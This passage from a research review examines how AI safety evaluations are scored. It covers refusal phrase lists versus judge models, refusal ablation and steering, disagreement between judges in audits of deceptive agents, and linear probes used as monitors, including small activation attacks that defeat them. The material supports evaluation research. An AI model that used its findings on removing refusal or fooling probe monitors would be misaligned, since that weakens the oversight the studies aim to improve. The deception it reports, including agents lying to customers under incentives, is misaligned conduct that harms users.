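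On Qwen, the random-ablation control had a large effect on both measures. The fall in refusals was 64% as large as with the selected units, and the rise in harmful answers was 56% as large. Yu and colleagues write that random ablation raised harmfulness much less. This is true of Llama but overstates the difference for Qwen, where random ablation nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. On Mistral, random ablation raised refusals and lowered harmful answers, so neither measure suggests that the random units carried refusal.

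For the intact Llama model, the percentages convert to 88 refusals and 77 harmful replies. These add up to 165, but there were only 159 replies, so at least six counted as both. With random units switched off, there were 60 refusals and 78 harmful replies, so at least 21 of the 159 replies were neither.

The 28 lost refusals may have turned into evasive, irrelevant or garbled text, which Llama Guard would label safe. Alternatively, the model may have been opening with a refusal and then complying, so the replies were already harmful and the control removed only the opening. Both explanations fit the totals, and distinguishing them would require both labels for each reply.

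The claim is that particular units produce refusal, so the refusal rate is the more direct test, and by that measure the Llama control wasn't neutral. The selected units still removed all 88 refusals, which supports a weaker version of the claim. Yu and colleagues also used only one random set per model, and another might have given a different result.

### Equal totals from different replies

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) compared phrase matching with a trained classifier on 900 replies to harmful requests, taken from six models edited to refuse less. The classifier separates refusals from disclaimers, and Young counted disclaimers as non-refusals because the model goes on to attempt an answer. The paper reports enough to reconstruct the reply-by-reply agreement between the two measures.

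With a strict list of phrases, 96.8% of the replies counted as non-refusals. The classifier's figure was 95.7%. A reader who saw only these totals would think that the two methods were interchangeable. But phrase matching found only 28.2% of the refusals that the classifier found, and just 37.9% of the replies it flagged were refusals according to the classifier. Those percentages imply the following counts:

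| | Classifier: refusal | Classifier: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase match: refusal | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| Phrase match: not a refusal | 28 | 843 | 871 |
| Total | 39 | 861 | 900 |

The totals are close because the 28 refusals the phrase list missed nearly cancel the 18 extra replies it flagged. The methods agree on 94.9% of replies, but refusals are so rare here that chance alone would produce 92.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.30.

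This does little harm if the researcher wants only an overall rate for these models, but it matters a great deal if they want to know which requests the models still refuse. The phrase list flags 29 replies as refusals, and the classifier classifies 18 of those as non-refusals.

Young's main results used a longer list that also included general words like "illegal" and "unethical". This list matched 28 of the classifier's 39 refusals, but it also flagged 222 replies that the classifier did not count as refusals, which lowered the non-refusal rate to 72.2%. The longer list therefore catches many more refusals than the shorter one, but its total count is much less accurate.

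Young attributes the gap mainly to disclaimers followed by answers. Disclaimers can't explain all of it, because the classifier found only 189 in the whole set. For Qwen2.5 7B, the longer list flagged 75 of 150 replies, while the classifier found 34 disclaimers and no refusals. At least 41 of the flagged replies must have been plain answers that contained a listed word. The list would flag an answer just for mentioning that something is illegal.

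These errors don't affect all models equally, so they can reverse a comparison. Qwen2.5 had the highest refusal rate of the six models by the longer list, at 50%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at 13.3%. When measured by the classifier, Qwen2.5's rate was 0% and Llama 3.1's was 6.7%. Young notes that the classifier can also be wrong, and that neither method measures whether an answer would help someone do harm.

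### Stronger steering, weaker agreement

Agreement between the measures can also change with the strength of an intervention. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered models towards refusal and counted refusals with a phrase list. To check the list, they had an independent judge label 160 completions, half of them refusals, from eight steering strengths.

The phrase list flagged 47 completions as refusals, 46 of them correctly, but it missed 34 of the 80 refusals. Many of those it missed were soft refusals. One reply, for example, objected that the request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype" but never used words like "I cannot".

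The wording of a refusal can depend on the direction used for steering. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal. Each could make Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts, according to a trained classifier. But some produced replies stressing that the model isn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion. "I don't understand" contains none of Arditi and colleagues' twelve phrases, so phrase matching could make that direction look ineffective.

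This complicates one of Khan and colleagues' conclusions. They tested whether a direction's geometry predicts how hard they have to push along it before the refusal rate rises by 10 points. They found a moderate relationship and argued that the true one is probably stronger, because missed refusals add noise to the data. That follows if the phrase list misses refusals equally often for every direction. But if some directions tend to produce stock phrases and others don't, part of the relationship could reflect wording rather than refusal.

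At the two highest strengths, agreement between the phrase list and the judge fell to 60% and then 50%. Half of the completions at each strength were refusals, so a rule that never flagged anything would also score 50%. These two figures are rough because each strength had about 20 completions, but agreement across the other six strengths was about 86%.

Khan and colleagues explain that strong steering made the text collapse into repetition, which contains no refusal phrases. The judge still classified half of the completions at the highest strength as refusals. So some of the disagreement is probably about how to classify broken text, since a reply that repeats one word neither declines the request nor fulfills it.

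### Requiring coherent text

Broken text is a bigger problem for studies that try to remove refusal. If an intervention turns every reply into gibberish, it counts as a complete success under phrase matching, because no refusal phrases remain, but as a complete failure under a harm judge, because gibberish is safe. Neither result shows that the model has stopped working.

Before counting refusals, Khan and colleagues removed completions as broken if they had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were extremely improbable under the unsteered model. This removed about 24% of the completions at one layer. Some broken completions would still count as refusals. One that only repeated "I cannot help" would pass all three rules, because no single token repeats consecutively and repetitive text is easy to predict.

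Dropping broken replies also gives a different rate from counting them as failures. Suppose steering produces 100 replies, of which 24 are broken and 38 are refusals. The refusal rate is 50% among the 76 replies that still make sense and 38% among all 100, which is the rate users would encounter.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, kept the broken replies in and counted them as failures. For each reply, M is 1 if it is a refusal and Q is 1 if it is coherent. The score is the average over all replies:

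success at inducing refusal = average of M × Q

success at removing refusal = average of (1 − M) × Q

Gibberish now scores 0 in both directions. A judge model labels each reply "Yes" for a refusal, "No" for any other coherent reply, or "Invalid" for severe repetition or incoherence. The judge's instructions are ambiguous about irrelevant replies. They first list "no meaningful answer" as a reason for "Invalid", but later restrict that label to repetition and incoherence.

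In Qwen2.5 3B, removing three or five directions instead of one began to damage the text, which lowered the success score because the score required coherence. A refusal rate alone could have made these larger interventions look at least as good as removing one direction.

The combined score still merges different kinds of failure. When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, ablation worked poorly on both models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B kept refusing, whereas Qwen2.5 3B refused less but became much less coherent. Wang and colleagues could tell these failures apart because they reported the share of incoherent replies separately.

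A coherent reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, and this score counts it as a success. The measures treat the in-between replies like this:

| Reply | Phrase match | Harm judge | StrongREJECT score | Non-refusal and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft refusal | Refusal removed | No harm | 0, if the judge recognises it | Failure, if the judge recognises it |
| Disclaimer, then a harmful answer | Refusal intact, if the disclaimer uses a listed phrase | Harm | High or 0, depending on r | Success or failure, depending on M |
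| Coherent but useless answer | Refusal removed | No harm | Usually low | Success |
| Gibberish | Refusal removed | No harm | Close to 0 | Failure |

Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case of coherent but useless answers. They translated harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data, then translated the replies back into English. Counting replies without refusal phrases as successes gave a success rate of 96.0% across three models, while a judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. For one of the models, they read 50 replies selected by a scoring model and found that 31 only translated the request into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task.

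### One request, a hundred replies

Repeating a request gives each measure more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak and sampled 100 replies to each at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They counted a request as a success if the evaluation procedure passed at least one reply.

| Evaluation | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
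| No refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Judge with StrongREJECT instructions | 50% |
| Manual review | About 42% |

All three automated measures gave 0% with one reply per request. The same unmodified model therefore looks perfectly safe or completely unsafe, depending on the number of replies and the measure.

The 100% figure means only that every request received at least one reply without a listed phrase. That doesn't require many such replies. If 5% of the replies to a request lacked a refusal phrase, the chance of getting at least one such reply in 100 samples would be 99.4%, by the formula for repeated samples in the section on unlearning. Nguyen and colleagues found that some replies were incoherent text containing words from the request.

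The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 0.7% of harmless replies as harmful, about half of the requests would count as successes after 100 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A judge that is accurate enough for single replies may therefore be unreliable when researchers count only the most harmful of 100 replies.

That probably isn't the main explanation for the 50% here, because the manual review largely agreed with the judge about the replies the judge had passed. But the review was informal and relied on one author's sense of what counted as success. The judge was a different model from the one in the original StrongREJECT tests, so its accuracy isn't established. The procedures may also have judged different replies, since a separate scoring model picked the reply given to the trained classifier.

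Even with these doubts, 42% is far from zero. Counting missing refusal phrases greatly exaggerated how often the model gave harmful answers, but using only one reply per request made it seem that the model never would. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, and leave this for further study.

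## How much a verdict depends on the judge model

A judge model can detect a soft refusal or a useless answer that a phrase list misses. But researchers have to choose the model and write its instructions, and those choices can change the result even when the completions stay the same.

### What a judge consists of

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft tool for auditing AI systems that records every choice behind a reported rate. Several of those choices define the judge. The rubric describes the behaviour and what counts as an example of it, and the evidence standard sets how clear an example must be before the judge flags it. The researcher puts both into a prompt, picks a model to apply it and, if the judge gives several labels, chooses a rule for combining them into one verdict.

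Judge rubrics differ in what they count as a refusal. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, told their judges to count any attempt to fulfil a request, even a partial one, as a non-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used the labels refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. A reply that corrects a harmful premise, such as the edited Llama's explanation that the Earth is round, counts as safe compliance under their prompt.

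*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether customer-service agents lie about what a customer is owed, after a neutral question has confirmed that the agent knows the right answer. Its standard of evidence is unusually strict, because the judge must quote the false claim and a program counts a lie only if the quote matches something the agent wrote. This keeps invented quotes from being counted, but the judge can still misread a real one.

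The combining rule matters most when a rubric has many parts. In the ASSERT audit described below, there are ten criteria, and a conversation fails if it fails any that apply to it. If all ten applied and the judge wrongly failed each one 2% of the time, independently, it would fail about 18% of faultless conversations. Splitting a rubric into more criteria can therefore make a system look worse even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

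### An audit of conversational deception

Fogliato and colleagues tested their tool on deception, which they defined without reference to belief or intent. Under their definition, a system misrepresents something if it makes a claim that matters to the user and conflicts with the documents and tool results supplied for the conversation. It also does so if it presents a claim as more certain or better verified than that material supports. This definition is broader than Ren and colleagues' definition of lying because it can include honest mistakes.

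Six of the ten criteria cover kinds of misrepresentation, such as false statements, invented sources and giving in to pressure over several turns. The other four cover good behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty, and a conversation fails one of these if the situation calls for the behaviour but the model doesn't show it. The researchers combined the six kinds of misrepresentation with four situations, such as a user who starts from a false premise, and had Grok 4.3 write five scenarios for each combination. Grok then played the user in 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, and a separate run of GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts.

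The compliance rate, which here means the share of transcripts without a violation, was 82%. When the same judge labelled the same transcripts five more times, the rate stayed between 81% and 83%. New conversations from the same scenarios gave rates from 82% to 87%, so Fogliato and colleagues treat differences of that size as noise. They then changed one part of the measurement at a time:

| Change | Compliance rate of GPT-5.5 |
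|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 as the judge | 95% |
| Judge flags any plausible evidence | about 80% |
| Judge flags only direct, unambiguous evidence | above 90% |
| GPT-5.5 plays the user | above 90% |

Only the last change produced new conversations. In the other rows, the system's responses are identical, but the rate still varies by 15 points. Replacing the judge with Grok had about the same effect as telling the original judge to require stronger evidence, which suggests that Grok may simply have a higher threshold.

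The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges disagreed on 26 of the 120 transcripts, even though their overall flagging rates were only two points apart. At least one judge flagged 36 transcripts, and both flagged only 10 of those. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 22 and Opus 24, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, no better than the agreement between the phrase list and the classifier in Young's data. Opus more often flagged mild concessions to a persistent user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

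Two judge models can report similar numbers of unsafe responses while disagreeing about which responses are unsafe. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies labelled the same 250 responses. One found 21 unsafe and the other 19, and they agreed on 95.2% of the labels. The paper concludes that its headline rates don't depend on one judge's calibration, which is a fair reading of the totals. But the counts and agreement rate also imply that, of the 26 responses at least one judge called unsafe, both judges called only 14 unsafe.

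The ten-part rubric might have caused the disagreement between GPT-5.5 and Opus, so Fogliato and colleagues also asked for a single overall judgement of each transcript. Both judges then gave a rate of 84%, but they still disagreed on 20 transcripts. Grok's rate was 99%, so the range across judges was again 15 points. When GPT-5.5 and Opus both failed a transcript under the original rubric, they mostly marked the same criteria. They disagreed mainly over whether a conversation was bad enough to flag.

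Two capable models can reach different verdicts even when they have the same written definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They tested 13 judges and found that they were generally unlikely to change their evaluations when the prompt's definition of safety differed from their own. A shared rubric may therefore standardise judges less than its level of detail suggests.

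### Three systems and three judges

Differences between judges would matter less if every judge ranked systems in the same order. Fogliato and colleagues ran the same scenarios on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, then had all three models judge all the transcripts. These are the compliance rates:

| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus 4.7 | Rate for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
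| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Whether GPT-5.5 or Opus looks more deceptive depends on which model is the judge. The GPT-5.5 judge ranks GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus by 18 points, while the Opus judge ranks Opus ahead by 17. Of the 120 Opus transcripts, the GPT-5.5 judge flagged 43 and the Opus judge flagged 4.

The ranking from the Grok judge deserves less weight. It flagged only 11 of the 360 transcripts. Based on the rates, one came from Opus, four from Grok and six from GPT-5.5, so a few different labels could have changed the order. GPT-5.5 did better than Grok under both of the judges that flagged more transcripts, so that comparison is better supported than the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus.

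GPT-5.5 and Opus each gave themselves the highest rate, which looks like self-preference. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists self-preference, sensitivity to the prompt and a preference for long answers among the known weaknesses of judge models. But the pattern could also arise without favouritism. If Opus learned in training to avoid giving in to pressure, it would make few such concessions itself and would also notice them in other systems. Three models are too few to separate these explanations, and without human labels for the transcripts we cannot tell which judge is most accurate.

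The choice of judge also changed which area appeared weakest. All three systems were weakest on false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and on holding their position under pressure when Grok was the judge. A developer who used the audit to decide what to fix could end up working on a problem that is specific to the judge.

### Where judges agree more

Fogliato and colleagues repeated the exercise for three other concerns. The choices hardly mattered for one of them, the inference of sensitive attributes, meaning a person's protected or private characteristics. Changing the judge, the combining rule or the type of scenario never moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. Rates on individual criteria still ranged from 0% to 50%, so the judges weren't agreeing merely because every answer passed. Perhaps judges can more easily detect whether a reply attributes a characteristic to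 someone than whether it creates a misleading impression.

For replies to people in crisis, the choice of scenarios mattered most. The rate differed by more than 30 points between worst-case scenarios and a natural mixture, while changing the combining rule moved it by 8 points. So neither deception nor the stable case is typical of everything a judge might measure.

Judges can also agree more about refusal than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, label millions of replies from 21 models. The judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On one test of hateful content, they put Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate at 8.61% and 8.71%. For the same model, they put harmful compliance at 0.11% and 1.12%, which differ by only about one percentage point but by a factor of ten. The judges disagreed mostly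 about replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

One of the two researchers also read 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These add up to 88, so the researcher must have agreed with both judges in at least 38 cases. That is possible only if the check used coarser labels than the comparison did, for example by treating refusal and safe compliance as the same. The check is therefore weak evidence about which judge is better.

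Two capable judges may agree closely on refusal, but a poor choice of judge can still distort a refusal study. Agnihotri and colleagues compared judges on 20 systems, made up of ten models with and without an edit that suppresses refusal. Two people labelled ten replies from each system and agreed on 195 of the 200. The researchers then correlated the refusal counts from each automated judge with the human counts:

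| Judge | Correlation with human counts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | about 0.98 |
| GLM-4 | about 0.79 |
| Phrase match | about 0.75 |
| GPT-oss | negative |

GLM-4, which has nine billion parameters, did barely better than phrase matching. GPT-oss did worse, although it is the larger of the two open models, so size alone doesn't predict how well a model judges. These correlations compare totals for each system, so they can hide errors that cancel out within a system, or overcounting of refusals by the same amount for every system.

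When Agnihotri and colleagues had GLM-4 and the small model SmolLM2 judge the full set of replies, both labelled nearly all replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled as non-refusals. Researchers who relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that the edit to remove refusal had no effect.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

Researchers who have chosen a judge model still have to write its prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In half of them, Zhang asked the judge to break a reply into separate claims and assess each one, and in the other half to give one overall assessment. Zhang also varied whether the prompt gave the judge the role of an expert or used neutral language, and wrote three versions of each combination that were meant to be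 equivalent. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in question.

The judge applied each prompt to the same replies from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. These are the lowest and highest harmful rates for each model:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
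| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from rewording the judge's prompt. With the claim-by-claim method and an expert role, DeepSeek's rate was 13.3% when the prompt called the judge an "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% under the third version, which called it a "seasoned content safety specialist". The job title can't be the whole explanation, because the third version also gave DeepSeek the highest rate among the neutral prompts, which had no title.

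The effect probably comes mostly from copyright requests. Across the 12 prompts, the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points for these requests and by at most 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so a swing of that size can move the overall rate by about 10 points. The overall rate moved by about 12 points, averaged over the six models. Zhang suggests that replies to copyright requests are hard to classify because some only paraphrase a protected text. The definition of harm may add to the difficulty, since a page of a novel isn't obviously "actionable information".

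Wording matters less in research on weapons or hacking, but it still matters too much to ignore. The rate for chemical and biological requests moved by 4.3 points, which is large compared with that category's average of 5.5%.

Rankings were more stable than rates. DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, but models in the middle changed places. Sonnet looked safer than GLM-5 under most of the claim-by-claim prompts, while the two had almost the same rate under most of the others. A comparison of a model before and after an intervention has the same problem when the effect is small, unless both measurements use exactly the same prompt. Even then, the prompt's wording could affect the two sets of replies differently.

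Zhang also tried a design with three judge models. The largest swing for any one system was 25.0 points, compared with 24.2 when Sonnet was the only judge. But each judge received a different subset of the prompts, so the results can't separate the effect of the judge model from the effect of the prompt wording. Zhang had no human labels and makes no claim about which prompt is most accurate.

### Judges against human labels

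To find out which judge is right, researchers need replies labelled by people. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) used 596 replies from HarmBench, each labelled by a majority vote of three people. Gao compared a classifier trained to judge whether replies are harmful with three small general-purpose models that answered the same question with "Yes" or "No".

Gao measured each judge's precision and its recall, another name for sensitivity, which is the share of the harmful replies that the judge flagged. Gao's figures imply that people labelled 270 completions harmful, or 45.3%. It is then possible to work out the attack success rate that each judge would have reported:

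| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% |

The reported rate for the same completions could be anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge model. The two Qwen models missed most of the harmful replies but were usually right when they flagged one, so checking only the flagged replies would have made them look good. Detecting the misses also requires labels for the replies the judge passed.

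The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because HarmBench's developers built this set of completions to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the prompt for the general models, and Zhang's results suggest that another wording might have raised their recall. All three have seven billion parameters or fewer, so the figures don't describe the much larger models that many recent studies use. The way a harmful answer is framed can also mislead judges.

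The judging method matters even when the underlying model is the same. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, from September 2026, compared six methods on replies that people had labelled. Five methods used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, and the sixth was the HarmBench classifier, which needs no general-purpose model.

JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each one, was the most accurate method. It matched the human label for 92.3% of 400 replies, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attempts as successful. The JailbreakBench method, which gives each reply one overall verdict, had the lowest combined score for precision and recall.

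The differences were larger on a second set of 330 replies, which contained no refusals. JADES matched the human labels for 95.2% of them and JailbreakBench for 85.5%. A judge that never flagged a reply as successful would have matched 77.9%, because people had labelled only 73 of the replies as successful. Only 64.7% of the replies that JailbreakBench flagged were successes according to the human labels.

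Each set of replies came from researchers who had also proposed one of the six methods. The first set came with JADES, so JADES's lead there may partly reflect shared assumptions about what counts as success. JADES also led on the second set, which came with a rival method, JailMeter, and this is better evidence for JADES. However, its lead over StrongREJECT was small, about 11 replies in 400 on the first set. Dev and colleagues report that in other domains a simple rubric has matched or beaten more complicated methods, so splitting up the request may not always be worth the extra work.

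### The case for using judges

Researchers accept these problems because many behaviours have no typical wording. Anthropic used a judge to measure two behaviours that no list of phrases could define: delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's delusions, and self-preferential bias, in which it favours itself. The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, scored conversations with 16 models for how strongly the behaviour was present, and the headline rate is the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10. The choice of cut-off also affects the rate, but without a judge somebody would have had to read every conversation.

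On some tasks, judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels for whether a reply violated a given rule, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9%. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a judge labelled acts of deception in the logs of a social game. Kappa was 0.709 between people and the judge, and 0.792 between people.

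Studies of deception outside games have found similar or better agreement. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.916 for its judge on deceptive responses. That judge also read the model's reasoning, which may contain direct evidence of an attempt to mislead. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o matched one person's labels on 86% of 50 replies. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 94%, and 76% agreement would be much weaker support for the judge.

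High agreement on one kind of reply doesn't guarantee high agreement on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges identified explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields like finance. The quality of human labels also varies by subject. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled 600 scenarios for deception and agreed closely in most domains, but their kappa was only 0.554 for responses about education. When experts disagree that much, a judge that differs from one of them may not be wrong.

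A judge can also be reliable enough for one conclusion but not for another. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* tested five judges on 60 human-labelled conversations, and kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.64 on one half of the set and 1.00 on the other, so a score based on 30 conversations can depend heavily on which ones the researchers pick.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* used four alternative judge models to relabel conversations from three of the models it had tested. The lie rates they found differed from the main judge's by an average of 3 to 7 points, and by as much as 20 points in single cases. But every judge found more lies when the agents were instructed to deceive than when they had only a financial incentive. Across the fifteen models whose conversations the researchers had kept, the lie rates in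 those two conditions were 63.3% and 21.9%, a gap far larger than the typical difference between judges. Estimates of how often customers caught a lie depended more on the judge. On that measure, GPT-5.4 mini, one of the alternative judges, differed from the main judge by an average of 27 points.

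## Probes against behaviour in detecting deception and unsafe answers

A judge model can rate another model's reply only after that reply is written. A probe uses activations that the replying model computes anyway, so it can give a score before the reply begins. In one timing test in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), running a model over the prompt took about 1.2% of the time needed to generate a reply and have a judge rate it. This makes probes attractive as monitors, provided their scores track what the model does.

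### How researchers train and score a probe

Training a linear probe starts with a set of activations, each labelled 1 or 0. For an activation x, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and a constant b to give a high p to examples labelled 1 and a low p to the rest, by minimising the average loss. The loss is −log p for an example labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for an example labelled 0. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, because an activation has thousands of entries and a probe trained on a few hundred examples could otherwise fit chance patterns in the data.

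The meaning of a probe's score depends on where the labels come from. For harmful requests, the label is usually the request's source dataset. For unsafe replies, it is usually a judge model's rating. For deception, it is often just whether the researcher told the model to be honest or deceptive. The probe will use anything that separates the two groups. A fault in Li and colleagues' software once put placeholder text into the training data, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the placeholders.

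To compute the AUROC, researchers compare every positive case with every negative one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + half the ties) / (all pairs)

AUROC is calculated without a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. To measure detection at a 1% false positive rate, researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the negative cases score above it, then count the share of positive cases above it. This detection rate can be low even when AUROC is high. Suppose every lie scores higher than 95% of honest replies but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, yet at a 1% false positive rate the monitor catches no lies.

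### The same probe against different rivals

Li and colleagues tested probes in five scenarios on four chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B) and two base models. With repeated runs, this gave 12 results per scenario. For each result, they subtracted the AUROC of a rival measure, usually one based on the model's reply, from the probe's AUROC.

The first scenario used requests wrapped in text that resembled either a benchmark or a casual conversation. The probe's AUROC was on average 0.385 higher than that of the baseline, a refusal-phrase match with 16 patterns. But the phrase match did worse than guessing on the chat models, with an AUROC between 0.312 and 0.487. The largest gap was 0.611, on one run of Qwen3, where the probe scored 0.923 and the phrase match 0.312. Reversing the phrase match's verdicts in that run would have raised its score to 0.688 and cut the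 gap to 0.235.

Li and colleagues then compared probes with judge models that their developers had trained to detect unsafe content. They did this separately for two targets, whether the request was harmful and whether the reply was unsafe:

| Rival | Probe's lead on harmful requests | Probe's lead on unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score from three judges | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Best single judge | +0.018 | −0.010 |

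The probes' lead of 0.08 over the three-judge pool on harmful requests falls to about 0.03 without Gemma, where the pool scored only 0.77. The figures for the best single judge are also rough, because Li and colleagues chose both the judge and the best of three probe types after seeing the results. On unsafe replies, the probes ranged from 0.04 ahead of the pool on Qwen3 to 0.06 behind it on Mistral.

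A coding error by Li and colleagues reversed the scores of a larger judge, Qwen2.5 72B, so the probe appeared to lead it by 0.818 on requests to Qwen3. The lead fell to 0.030 after they corrected the sign.

### A harmful request and an unsafe reply

In one example, a user asked Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model replied, "I can't fulfill that request." A probe trained to detect harmful requests scored this case 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe replies scored it 0.069. Both were right, but anyone who took the first score as a prediction of behaviour would have wrongly expected an unsafe reply.

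In the main audit, probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.98, but reached only 0.83 on unsafe replies.

The other scenarios gave very different results. When Li and colleagues changed the model's persona, the probe scored 0.204 higher than the competing method. But on Llama, reply length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995, while the probe scored 0.728. Length also outperformed the probe on Qwen3 and Gemma, and the probe did better only on Mistral, by 0.025. Length may be a sensible predictor here, because a model that complies tends to write more. But if a probe predicts the label no better than reply length does, its score is poor evidence that it detects anything specific to safety.

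With jailbreak templates, the probe and its rival mostly tied. The probe lost by 0.241 under sycophantic pressure, but the judges disagreed so much there that the labels are doubtful. It also lost by 0.217 on requests that mixed English with another language, where its scores were close to chance. Training it on ten languages instead of one changed the average by only −0.006. Across all 60 results, the probe's average lead was 0.027, mostly because large leads and large losses cancelled out.

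### A fairer test of prediction

The first scenario had two faults. Its prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, so a probe could score well by using those numbers. Some requests also appeared in both the training and test data.

Li and colleagues therefore ran a new study with constant numbering and kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split. The 1,000 prompts for each model formed 700 groups, one per request. New probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They labelled a reply "unsafe" if at least three of four judges rated it that way.

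| Model | Unsafe replies | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |
| Mistral 7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |

The last column is the most informative. Half of the requests were harmful. If all 49 of Llama's unsafe replies answered harmful requests, a probe that only recognised such requests would score about 0.76 on the full set and 0.5 on the harmful requests alone. The actual score of 0.973 means that Llama's activations contain a lot of information about which harmful requests it will answer. The weaker results in the audit therefore don't prove that probes can detect only the topic of a request.

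The new probes still depend on judges, so an error that the judges share counts as a correct label. There are also few positive cases, and for Qwen3 the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.807 to 0.947. The result also depends on the format. When Li and colleagues used plain text instead of Llama's chat format, the AUROC was 0.808, although this also changed the replies.

Probes trained on this scenario also detected harmful requests in a different dataset, scoring 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies.

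### Robustness and cause

A probe can predict well and still be easy to fool. Li and colleagues made small changes to the activations to mislead the probes, and left the replies unchanged. In all ten cases they attacked, the AUROC fell almost to zero, so the probe ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The attack requires direct access to the activations, so a user couldn't carry it out by rewording a prompt. In six of the ten cases, the probe's AUROC was already below 0.5 before the attack, so the test is weak evidence about how well a good probe would hold up.

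Prediction also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues compared three methods of measuring causal effects. Steering shifts the model's activations along the probe's direction. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the results of activation patching. Distributed alignment search learns a direction along which swapping activations between prompts changes the output. If all three methods detect the same mechanism, they should roughly agree on which prompts show large effects, so Li and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair.

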